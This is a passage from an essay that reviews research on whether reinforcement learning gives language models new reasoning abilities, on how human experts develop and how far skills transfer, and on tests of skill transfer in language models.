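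They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through the same set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, the average score on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% at k = 1 and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% at k = 256. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number stopped being solvable.

The newly solved problems alone do not prove new ability. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts without having learned anything. A second experiment, by Chen and colleagues, gives better evidence. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

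Their checker scores a failure −1 instead of 0, so even when every answer in a group fails, training can presumably make those answers less probable, which leaves more probability for answers the model hasn't tried. The rule that such a group gives no signal comes from GRPO's way of comparing answers within a group and doesn't apply to all reinforcement learning. Failures still give the model much less guidance than a success would.

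### Longer training on more varied problems

Wen and colleagues report that the developers of ProRL, a 2025 project in prolonged reinforcement learning, thought earlier experiments might have stopped too soon and kept to a single field. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares the ProRL model with its base model on puzzles that involve colouring linked points so that no two neighbours match. On three versions, the base model solved 10% to 14% of puzzles at the first attempt and the ProRL model solved 96% to 100%. With more attempts, the base model reached 100% on all three, needing 64 attempts on one, 512 on another and 2,048 on the third.

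On a version with 20 points, the ProRL model solved 88% of the puzzles in one attempt and 98% in two, while the base model solved none in either case. Two attempts are far too few to establish that the base model cannot solve them. Still, the improvement is very large in practice, and larger than any in the mathematics tests of Yue and colleagues.

The range of training tasks may explain why long training helped in some experiments but narrowed the model's abilities in others. Model size may matter too. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes the Guru models, which were trained on problems from several fields. On AIME, the pass@k curves of the 7-billion-parameter model and its base crossed, but those of the 32-billion-parameter pair never did. On logic puzzles of a kind probably rare in the original training text, both sizes solved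 problems that their base models did not. According to the study, pass@k is also sensitive to the settings used to sample answers, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from where two curves cross.

### Controlling what the model saw first

Nobody outside the company knows exactly what text Qwen's developers trained it on, so it is difficult to say what was new to the model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on invented arithmetic stories. A story might give the number of elephants in one valley and the total number of animals in a zoo, and ask for a quantity that follows from them. The researchers could set how many calculations each story required, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

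The base models, with 100 million parameters, learned from stories with 2 to 10 calculations. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning on stories from one of four difficulty ranges and measured pass@128.

On stories with up to 10 calculations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found for ordinary mathematics. Training on stories with 11 to 14 calculations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 in that range. It also raised pass@128 on stories with 15 to 20 calculations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42%. Training on stories that were too easy or too hard helped much less.

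This largely reconciles the two camps. A base model has often seen problems similar to familiar school and competition mathematics, so reinforcement learning may have little to add at large k. New abilities appear when the problems are slightly too hard for the model but it already has the component skills they require.

Reinforcement learning did not supply those parts. In another experiment, the models learned long problems in one setting and only the simplest ones in a second setting, and then practised both with rewards. They failed to master the second setting if it had made up 0.1% or less of the original training data, but with 1%, they learned to solve even its problems with 20 calculations. The original data held 10 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so 1% is roughly 100 million tokens. Reinforcement learning reduced the models' need for examples of hard problems,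 but they still needed many simple examples from the second setting.

Worked examples and rewards also complemented each other. With the same amount of computation, a mixture of reinforcement learning and imitation on the 11-to-14 range did 10.8% better on the hardest stories than reinforcement learning alone.

### How better steps make new solutions possible

Practice on easier problems can enable a model to solve much harder ones. Suppose that a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, and even with 256 attempts it will succeed less than 1% of the time. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, its chance of getting all 20 right rises to 36%. The model may never have been rewarded for solving a problem that long, and it could already do each step some of the time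 before the training.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on small tasks it can already solve lets it build long chains of reasoning that were previously missing. Zhang, Neubig and Yue also cite an experiment by Yuan and colleagues on combining functions. For instance, a model might have to work out the result of reversing a word and then doubling each letter. After reinforcement learning, models could handle combinations that they had not practised and that their base model could not handle.

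The models that Abreu and colleagues trained by imitation on invented facts had trouble learning to combine skills. They answered only about a third of new two-step questions correctly when they did not write down the first step. Rewarding the final answer trains a model to connect the steps correctly. The tasks are quite different, though, so these results do not directly compare imitation with reinforcement learning.

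### Lessons at the edge of a model's ability

Human teachers commonly recommend practising slightly beyond one's level, and Cai and colleagues turned this advice into a three-round training procedure. In each round, they had a student model try every training problem 256 times and picked out the problems that it solved only rarely or narrowly failed to solve. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these, and the student learned to imitate them. They then trained the student with reinforcement learning on a range of problems suited to its level.

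They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two years of AIME and on MATH500. Compared with the base models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points on average, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8. Across the five models, the total number of problems left unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538 but failed on 38 others that the base models had solved. Chance alone would have moved about as many problems each way, so most of the net gain is probably real.

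The source of the gain is less clear. The teacher supplied only a few solutions, but they were for exactly the problems on which the student received no reward, and distillation is known to raise pass@k. The main comparison doesn't include a model that imitated the same solutions without reinforcement learning afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that a few dozen well-chosen examples combined with rewards can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but it doesn't show how much the rewards contributed.

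Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% of them within 256 attempts, yet Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to judge AIME solutions. The test settings may have lowered its score, perhaps by cutting off long answers. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to work within those settings. Each AIME also has only 30 problems, so a gain of 10 percentage points means three more problems solved.

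### Problems that a model sets for itself

In all these experiments, people or their programs supplied the problems. In two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the model supplies them. In Absolute Zero, a model invents small programming puzzles, such as predicting what a program will print, and then tries to solve them. A computer runs the program, so the correct answer is determined independently of the model's own answer.

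R-Zero starts with two copies of a base model. The first copy is rewarded for writing questions to which the second gives its most common answer about half the time. The second copy then trains on those questions, and its own most common answer counts as correct.

The "zero" in these names refers to the training problems. Both systems start from models that have learned mathematics, programming and ordinary language from human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters. People also designed the form of the puzzles and the programming language used to determine the correct answers. If reinforcement learning mostly combines and strengthens what a base model already has, such a system gets a great deal from people before it starts inventing problems.

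How far the gains can continue depends on how reliably answers can be checked. As in self-play, R-Zero's questions get harder as the model improves, but R-Zero has no score as reliable as the result of a game of Go. It treats the model's most common answer as correct, and that answer is more often wrong on harder questions. The R-Zero paper reports this decline in accuracy over successive rounds. Training then rewards the model for repeating its mistakes, which can stall its progress.

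Absolute Zero does not have this weakness, because running a program gives the right result no matter how hard the puzzle is. Progress could still stall if the model stopped producing puzzles it could learn from, or if getting better at them stopped helping it with other tasks.

### What would count as a new ability?

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so by the strictest definition no solution is ever new to it. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so they test what a model can do in about 128 to 1,024 attempts. That limit is sensible, but it is still a choice. The 20-step problem that a model solves once in 27,000 attempts is beyond its ability if the limit is 256 attempts, but well within it if the limit is 1,000,000.

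People can also agree about what an experiment found and disagree about what to call it. If a model knows every step of a solution and learns to put them together, one researcher will call this a new skill and another a better use of old ones. The first description seems more useful for the question of superhuman performance, because most human discoveries also combine known steps and we still call them discoveries.

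Other disagreements are about facts, and more experiments could settle them. Yue and colleagues found that when a base model rarely solves a hard problem, at least one of its correct answers usually has sound reasoning, while the results of Wen and colleagues imply that for many such problems none does. Experts could resolve this by marking the same solutions from the same models. Researchers also disagree about whether long training widens or narrows a model's range. To find out, someone would have to train copies of one base model for equally long, one on mathematics alone and the other on a broad mixture of tasks.

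The effect of scale is the least certain. The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek-R1, and the most carefully controlled experiment used models with only 100 million. A larger base model might have more of the components needed to build new solutions. It might also solve so many problems within a few hundred attempts that ordinary tests leave little room to detect new abilities.

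## Studies of how people become experts and how far their skills transfer

People can learn almost any skill that other people have, and in every field some students end up better than anyone who taught them. Chess, surgery and mathematics could not have advanced otherwise. Psychologists have studied for more than a century how people become experts and whether learning one skill helps them learn another. Their results are relevant to all three claims about machines, but people learn under such different conditions that few of the results apply directly to machines.

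### What a chess master remembers

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess position for five seconds to a master, a good club player and a beginner, and asked each to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

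The master therefore didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon thought he saw a real position as a handful of *chunks*, familiar groups of pieces he could remember as single units, such as a castled king behind three pawns. Someone who can hold four units in mind will recall 4 pieces if each unit is one piece, and 16 if each is a group of four. The players' timing fitted this idea, because they put down several related pieces quickly and then paused before the next group. Simon later estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns. He and Fernand Gobet reviewed later experiments and found that strong players keep a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up there by chance.

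Training can produce a memory like this from scratch. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, describe an experiment with a college student who could repeat a typical 7 random digits when he began and 79 after more than 200 hours of practice. A runner, he memorized groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for the mile. When the experimenters switched from digits to letters, his span fell back to about six, so the training had not improved his memory for letters.

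### How much of the difference practice explains

K. Anders Ericsson, one of the researchers who trained the student, later argued that practice accounts for most of the difference between experts and everyone else. In 1993, he and two colleagues defined *deliberate practice* as structured activity done explicitly to improve performance, rather than for pay or for fun. The best musicians they studied reported having practised alone for an average of about 10,000 hours by early adulthood, thousands more than the less accomplished ones.

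One way to test the claim is to correlate hours of practice with skill. Among 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires, the correlation was 0.42, which means that 18% (0.42 squared) of the variation in rating was associated with differences in practice. Players in that sample took between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of deliberate practice to become masters, an almost eightfold difference.

Hambrick and colleagues later combined 88 studies from several fields. Deliberate practice explained 14% of the differences in performance overall: 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in professions. People misremember how much they practised, which makes such figures too low. In an earlier analysis of chess studies, the average correlation between practice and performance was 0.49, equivalent to 24% of the differences. Allowing for measurement error raised the share to 34%, which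 is large for a single cause but leaves most of the differences unexplained.

Ericsson objected that 87 of the 88 studies did not measure deliberate practice as he defined it. Hambrick and colleagues replied that his definition kept shifting, since some of his papers required a teacher to design the practice and others let performers design it themselves. They also pointed out that he had earlier cited several of the rejected studies to support his own view. A narrow definition might still predict skill better than a broad one, but if Ericsson is right about the 87 studies, they can't be used as evidence for that.

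These percentages describe differences between people, not how much practice improves anyone. If a hundred violinists had all practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though none of them could play without it. This is probably part of the reason why practice explained only 1% of the differences among elite athletes, compared with 18% among athletes in general (Macnamara, Hambrick and Moreau, 2016, *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?*). The 1% figure still counts against Ericsson, who had claimed that practice and performance were closely related even among top performers.

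The tiny shares for education and professions may have a different cause. A chess player finds out within hours whether a plan worked, under rules that never change, while a manager may wait years for a result and then not know what produced it. In the 88 studies, practice explained a larger share in predictable activities than in unpredictable ones, which fits this explanation. Like AlphaGo Zero, people seem to gain most from practice when they can repeat a task and get a clear result.

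### Slow starters at the top

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a 2025 review in *Science*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues examine whether the best performers in the world develop in the same way as people who are very good. They draw on 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, chess players and opera composers, and compare the findings with those of 66 studies of young people and of adults below the top level. The best young performers tend to have started early, practised their own discipline more and practised others less. The pattern is reversed among top adults, where world-class performers progressed more slowly at first than those just below them and practised a wider range of disciplines.

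The table gives the size of these differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group.

| World-class performers compared with those just below | Sport | Science | Music | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More practice in other disciplines | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.39 | – |
| Slower early progress | 0.43 | 0.41 | – | 0.56 |

If both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen member of one group will exceed a randomly chosen member of the other about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. These tendencies are moderate, and many world-class performers are exceptions.

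The best evidence comes from sport. *Predictors of Junior Versus Senior Elite Performance are Opposite* (Barth, Güllich and colleagues, 2022) pooled 71 reports on 9,241 athletes and found the same reversal between juniors and adults. Only practice with a coach made a difference, and informal games with friends had a negligible effect at either age. Most of the data come from athletes' recollections of their childhood. The world-class athletes in the *Science* review had, on average, practised two other sports over nine years.

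Outside sport, the evidence is thinner than the table suggests. The comparison of chess ratings covers 24 players. The 15 who reached the world's top three averaged 48 Elo points higher at their peak than the 9 who ranked fourth to tenth, but 62 points lower at age 14. The figure for music comes from 911 operas by 59 composers, and the "other disciplines" are other genres of composition. "Slow" is also relative at this level. As a reader of the newsletter The Common Reader pointed out, one of the review's examples of someone who did not stand out early is the chess champion Viswanathan Anand, who won the Indian championship at 16 and became a grandmaster at 18.

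The review's most quoted finding is that top juniors and top adults are nearly 90% different people. Early success can still be a very good sign, as an example with similar proportions shows. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 young athletes reach an international junior championship, and 180 of them later reach a senior one. If these 180 make up 28% of all senior internationals, there are about 640 senior internationals, of whom about 460 come from the other 99,000 athletes. About 1,460 people then belong to at least one of the two groups, and 88% of them belong to just one. Yet 18% of the junior internationals reach the senior level, compared with less than 0.5% of the other athletes.

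In criticism that appears on the link-sharing site Bubbles, Alex Dimakis calls the inference from such figures a base-rate fallacy. The review itself reports that a junior international's odds of senior success are 49 times those of other athletes.

### Can selection reverse a correlation?

A more serious objection is that the slow starts of the best performers may be an illusion created by studying only the best. Downey's *Jumping to Conclusions* explains this effect, known as Berkson's paradox, with volleyball. Tall people have an advantage, so a short person is unlikely to play at a high level without being a very good jumper. Among competitive players, the shorter ones will therefore tend to jump higher, even if height and jumping ability are unrelated in the population.

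Michel Nivard makes this objection to Güllich and colleagues in a passage reproduced in Punditokraterne's Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (2025). He argues that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the population, and that the correlation reverses only because the researchers study people who are already elite.

Whether he is right depends on how people got into the samples. Take 1,000 young athletes, of whom 100 progress fast.

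| | World class as adults | National class as adults | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast early progress | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Slow early progress | 10 | 90 | 800 |

Fast starters make up half of the world-class adults but only 18% of the national-class ones, so even among the 130 elite adults, a fast start is associated with being world-class. But suppose researchers recruit their national-class athletes from national squads that include all 20 of the national-class fast starters and only 10 of the 90 slow starters. Fast starters then make up 67% of the national-class sample, compared with 50% of the world-class adults. A slow start now appears to be associated with being world-class, but only because of how the national-class athletes were recruited.

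In this example, selecting people by adult performance alone causes no reversal; the reversal appears only when the sample also favours early success. Readers of The Common Reader make the same distinction, and suggest either starting with elite adults and looking back or starting with promising children and following them forward. The comparison of world-class with national-class adults resembles the first design. But Barth and colleagues count members of a national squad as national class, and a federation may well choose its squad partly on youth results.

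*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint that combines simulations with long-term records from chess and athletics, also concludes that selection alone can weaken or reverse a predictor's apparent effect. The size of this distortion depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the researchers define the elite.

Güllich and colleagues had considered two other statistical explanations in their review. One is restriction of range, where a correlation shrinks because everyone in a sample is almost equally good. The other is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. They reject both because neither fits an association that turns negative. This is a fair answer to restriction of range, which pulls a correlation towards zero, but it doesn't answer Nivard's objection, since selection that favours early success can change a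 correlation's sign. Settling the question would require data on a whole cohort from childhood onwards, including those who gave up. It seems safe to say that nobody has to be a prodigy to reach the top, since 72% of senior international athletes had not competed at that level as juniors.

### How far one skill helps with another

Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published the classic experiments on the transfer of skills in 1901. They had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles until they became good at it, then tested them on other sizes and shapes. People improved on these too, but much less. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the tasks share elements. For example, learning to add helps with multiplication because long multiplication includes adding.

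Psychologists now distinguish *near transfer*, to very similar tasks, from *far transfer*, to tasks that share little with those practised. Claims of far transfer, especially from chess, are popular with parents and schools. In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren and found an average gain of 0.34 standard deviations in mathematics, reading and general cognitive skills, enough to move a child from the 50th to about the 63rd percentile.

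Nearly all those studies compared the chess pupils with children who carried on as usual. A new teacher's attention, or the excitement of doing something different, can raise scores for a while whatever the activity. Careful experimenters therefore use an *active control group*, whose members spend the same time on another new activity, such as draughts. In an English trial with 100 primary schools, chess lessons made no difference to mathematics results a year later, even though the control group had no special activity.

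Studies of music training show why the control group matters. Sala and Gobet's 2020 analysis covers 54 studies with almost 7,000 children. In studies that neither assigned children at random nor used an active control group, music training seemed to raise cognitive and academic scores by about 0.2 standard deviations. In the better designed studies, the effect was about zero.

Training in working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds, is perhaps the fairest test of transfer, because almost every kind of reasoning uses working memory. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 87 publications, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme found that people got better at memory tasks like those they had practised, but showed no convincing gain in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic compared with active control groups. In 2019, Sala, Gobet and others reviewed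 such meta-analyses and estimated that cognitive training had no effect on tasks unlike those practised, after correcting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues (2017) found in *Checking the “Academic Selection” argument* that chess players outperform other people on tests of cognitive skills. If chess lessons don't cause the difference, the most likely explanation is that people with stronger cognitive skills are more inclined to take up chess and keep playing.

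Studies of training are limited because they typically cover only dozens of hours and test people who already have years of general learning. They also don't rule out that some skills transfer widely. A child who learns to read can use the skill in history, chemistry and cookery. This is consistent with Thorndike's account, because reading is an element of all three. Skills like reading transfer more widely than chess because far more tasks involve them.

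### How broad practice might help all the same

Güllich and colleagues offer three explanations for why nine years of other sports would help someone become a world-class rower. Only one depends on anything carrying over from one discipline to another, so the other two could hold even if far transfer is close to zero.

The *search-and-match hypothesis* is that children who try several disciplines are more likely to find the one that suits them. Suppose that a child's aptitude for each sport is independent of the others and follows a bell curve. On average, the child's aptitude for the best of three sports will be about 0.85 standard deviations higher than for a single sport picked at random, even if no skills transfer between them. The true gain must be smaller, because real aptitudes are correlated and children don't always recognise their best sport.

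According to the *limited-risks hypothesis*, variety protects people from career-ending problems such as overuse injuries, burnout and being stuck in a discipline they no longer enjoy. This explanation doesn't involve skill transfer either.

The *enhanced-learning-capital hypothesis* is mostly about transfer of the ability to learn. People who have trained under several coaches with different methods may have found out what works for them, and so may adapt faster to new tasks. Most studies of far transfer would miss this effect, because they test whether trained children score higher on an exam, not whether they learn the next skill faster. The evidence for the hypothesis is still indirect. Güllich and colleagues note that the other disciplines a performer has practised need not resemble their main one. If shared elements explained the benefit, similar disciplines ought to help most, so this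 observation fits better with matching and reduced risk. Following athletes who tried other sports and then returned to their first one might be a better test. If they improved more per hour of training than equally talented athletes who had never left, learning capital would be the natural explanation.

Breadth may also have no effect. Apart from the selection problem, family money could explain the results, since coached practice in three sports costs more than practice in one. The sports psychologist Edson Filho notes in Scientific American's *Here’s how much practice you need to become the best* that the review leaves out money and coaching.

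### How students overtake their teachers

People surpass their teachers mainly because they don't learn by imitation alone. A running coach can help runners improve without being faster than they are. In one of Ericsson's descriptions of deliberate practice, the teacher designs exercises, and the student works through them alone between lessons and learns from the results. The student who memorised 79 digits had nobody to copy, but he knew after each attempt whether he was right, and he invented a method that worked.

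Others can then start where someone like him stopped. The record for memorising digits in this way is now 547, according to Hambrick and colleagues. Knowledge accumulates like this in most fields, and much of what looks like individual brilliance is the luck of being born after someone else's discovery. Developers train language models in a similar order, first on human text and then with reinforcement learning.

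Go offers a chance to see what people do with a teacher far better than any human. Shin (2023) and his colleagues used a superhuman program to score professional players' decisions between 1950 and 2021. Their dataset has more than 5.8 million moves, according to City University of Hong Kong's *Unleashing human potential*. The score for a move is

100 − (Q_best − Q_played)

where Q is the program's estimate, in per cent, of the chance of winning after the move it prefers and after the move the player chose. If the preferred move gives 52% and the player's gives 49%, the score is 97. Scores stayed about level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017, Scientific American reports. Players also introduced new moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo such moves had tended to be worse than familiar ones, and afterwards new moves went together with better decisions.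 Shin and his colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar improvement in 749,190 professional moves. The improvement was greatest early in the game, and the players' choices came to agree more with the program's suggestions. The players may have understood the program's ideas, or they may only have memorized its openings.

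In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player who writes as tuesdaybornwhale thinks the improvement was mostly memorisation. An earlier paper by members of the same research group had found improvement only up to move 60, and the 2023 paper covers only those moves. A full game lasts about 240 moves, and in this player's experience the important decisions come later.

Shin and his colleagues had tested for memorisation. They reasoned that memorised play should stop improving once someone departs from the program's favourite move or reaches a position not in the records, but they found that the improvement continued. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale replies that Go players memorise sequences for one corner at a time, not positions of the whole board. In one of the blogger's own practice games, the full position was new by move 7, according to a database of 80,000 games, but both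 players were still following memorised sequences at move 36. A new whole-board position is therefore weak evidence that players have begun working out their own moves.

That explains the opening convincingly, but the lack of improvement after move 60 is weaker evidence than it looks. The score measures how much mistakes reduce a player's chance of winning, which depends on how close the game is. On an empty board, raising White's compensation for moving second from 6.5 to 7.5 points lifts White's chance of winning from 44% to 60% on the blogger's computer. Once one side is far ahead, a one-point mistake hardly changes the odds. Players could therefore improve late in the game without a change in the score, so counting lost points would be a better test.

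The best players may still have learned a great deal. Lantz's *Go Lives* describes a match in which the top player, Shin Jinseo, took a two-stone head start against KataGo, lost the first game and won the next two. The head start reflects KataGo's greater strength, but three games are too few to measure the gap.

### What carries over to machines

Chess champions do not go on to outperform everyone in medicine, so human expertise gives no support to the idea that mastering one domain leads to mastering all of them. But a person can be a general learner even if their skills transfer poorly, since the same champion could have become a doctor with different training. Forethought's distinction between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it therefore applies to brains too.

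Weak transfer between skills limits a person more than it would limit a machine. At four hours a day, 10,000 hours of practice take almost seven years, so nobody can master more than a few fields. A chess master also can't copy the tens of thousands of patterns they have learned into a pupil's head. Developers can run many practice sessions at once and copy the resulting model as often as they like, provided a machine can practise the task and check the results.

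The advantage of broad early practice is harder to apply to AI models. Models don't get injured or bored, and developers choose their tasks, so two of the proposed explanations, reduced risk and a better match between person and field, have no obvious counterpart. Only the learning-capital hypothesis, that varied practice improves later learning, would matter for models, and the data on people can't separate it from the others. We also can't learn much from studies of chess lessons about a model that learns from text on thousands of subjects at once, which no person has ever done.

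## Tests of skill transfer in language models

To learn whether a language model's skills transfer, researchers have to test the model directly. They use "transfer" for at least three different findings, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

One test of skill transfer is whether further training on nothing but mathematics makes a model better at law. This requires testing the same model before and after the training, and keeping legal material out of the training data. Comparing many models can show whether scores in law and mathematics rise together, but a common cause could produce that correlation without either skill helping the other. A third test is whether a model can learn an unfamiliar card game from a page of rules and a few sample hands. This requires a game that is new to the model, and preferably some people who are given the same page for comparison.

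People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but training someone's working memory does little to improve their reasoning. A correlation between two skills is therefore poor evidence that practising one improves the other.

### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 freely available models that had become good at mathematics through extra training. They used four benchmarks in each of three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (such as programming, science and planning), and tasks that need little reasoning (such as answering questions about a passage or following formatting instructions).

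Their measure, the *Transferability Index*, compares relative gains:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

If a model's score rises from 40 to 60 in mathematics (a 50% gain) and from 50 to 55 in programming (a 10% gain), its index for programming is 20. A negative index means that the model got worse at the other tasks.

The training method mattered most. Of the 15 models whose indices the paper lists, nine were trained to imitate written solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and six were trained with reinforcement learning. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine supervised models had negative indices, while five of the six reinforcement learning models had positive ones. On other reasoning tasks, eight of the nine supervised models and all six reinforcement learning models had positive indices, so the paper's summary that most models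 fail to transfer their gains is too pessimistic about reasoning.

This comparison is slightly biased against imitation. All six reinforcement-learning models started as base models, while seven of the nine imitation-trained models started from models already trained to follow instructions. Base models are bad at following instructions, so almost any further training may help them, while models that could already follow instructions had more ability to lose.

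Huan and colleagues therefore trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives their average scores as percentages.

| | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
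| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The copy trained by imitation learned nearly as much mathematics as the copy trained by reinforcement learning, but it lost more than half its score on tasks that need little reasoning. (The paper gives the reinforcement-learning model's average on other reasoning tasks as 60.0, but the four underlying scores average 51.0.)

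Most of the apparent transfer to other reasoning comes from one benchmark, ACPBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about planning. The base model scored 10.7% on it, which is worse than guessing unless each question has ten or more options. Both trained copies scored above 65%. It seems likely that the base model often failed to answer in the required form and that any training on questions and answers would have fixed this. Recalculated from the other three benchmarks alone, the index is about 15 for the reinforcement-learning model and about zero for the imitator, compared with published values of 80 and 69. Learning mathematics by trial and error helped modestly with science and programming.

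The imitator's losses may also come partly from how it answers rather than what it knows. Its score on a test of telling facts from invented claims fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, which is too low to be explained by forgetting alone. When asked to write a resignation email, it produced a stream of "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were solving a hard equation. The model is worse for users either way, but a problem with how it answers is probably easier to fix than a gap in knowledge.

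Reinforcement learning seems to do less damage because it changes the model less. It makes answers that the model already writes more likely, whereas imitation trains the model to reproduce someone else's text. Huan and colleagues measured how far the models' word probabilities had moved from the base model's (their KL divergence). On a test of following instructions, the figure was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 for another copy that had imitated shorter solutions. Staying close to the base model may also limit the method, and it is why Yue and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

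Huan and colleagues also compared two versions of a model called General-Reasoner, trained on 232,000 examples from mathematics, chemistry, business and other subjects. Even with this broader material, the version trained by imitation had an index of −57 on tasks that need little reasoning, while the version trained with reinforcement learning had an index of 39. Reinforcement learning did not always produce a positive index, since DAPO-Qwen-32B, whose solutions Wen and colleagues examined, had an index of −7.

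Training a model on several subjects at once is sensible, but it makes transfer hard to measure. If a model practises both mathematics and chemistry and improves at chemistry, the chemistry practice alone may explain the improvement. The Guru models have the same problem because they were trained on several fields. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model on every field and each other copy on all but one, leaving out a different field each time, then test every copy on the omitted fields.

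### Why scores rise together

Models that score higher in one subject tend to score higher in others. The research institute Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

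Some of this correlation comes from comparing models of different ages. Suppose that two old models score 10 and 12 in mathematics and 14 and 11 in programming, and two new ones score 80 and 85 in mathematics and 88 and 83 in programming. Within each generation, the model that scores higher in mathematics scores lower in programming, a correlation of −1. Across all four models, the correlation is about 0.99, because both new models beat both old ones in both subjects. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures, since some benchmarks have scores for models released as much as six years apart.

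A single number may summarize most of a model's benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a statistical method to put models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale, so that researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI uses this method for its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks, and finds that a model's score on the index predicts its scores on individual benchmarks well.

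Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to benchmark results, looking for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The best sum accounted for about half the variation and gave every listed benchmark a positive weight of similar size. Few models had scores on every benchmark, so the analysis filled in missing scores with those from similar models, which may make the benchmarks appear to agree more than they do.

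Earlier studies disagreed on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* describes one 2023 study of language models that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found only one. The number depends on which models and tests are analysed, so a single factor is not a fixed property of language models.

Even a perfect correlation between scores on different tasks would not show what causes it. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want all of them. If a developer bought enough training data every year to add ten points in mathematics and ten in law, the two scores would rise together even if neither skill helped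 the other. The law score would stop rising if the developer stopped buying legal data, but nobody can see that from the scores of models whose developers kept buying it.

The second component in the analysis is weak evidence for the contingent world, because it was only borderline significant. It separates models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all from Anthropic's Claude family, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software and act for the user, and this apparently did not make them exceptional at mathematics.

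Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests that transfer is limited, since a company wouldn't need to buy separate material for each industry if skills transferred freely. But the essay notes that the same data might also produce excellent transfer. It proposes a benchmark of something unusual that no developer has trained for, to see whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

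The results of Huan and colleagues suggest a world between the two, at least for one model of modest size. Training it on mathematics alone improved its science and programming a little, which would not happen in the fully contingent world, but improved its mathematics far more.

Even in the contingent world, models could keep improving in every domain, but only while developers had the money and data to train for each one.

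### Learning a task from its instructions

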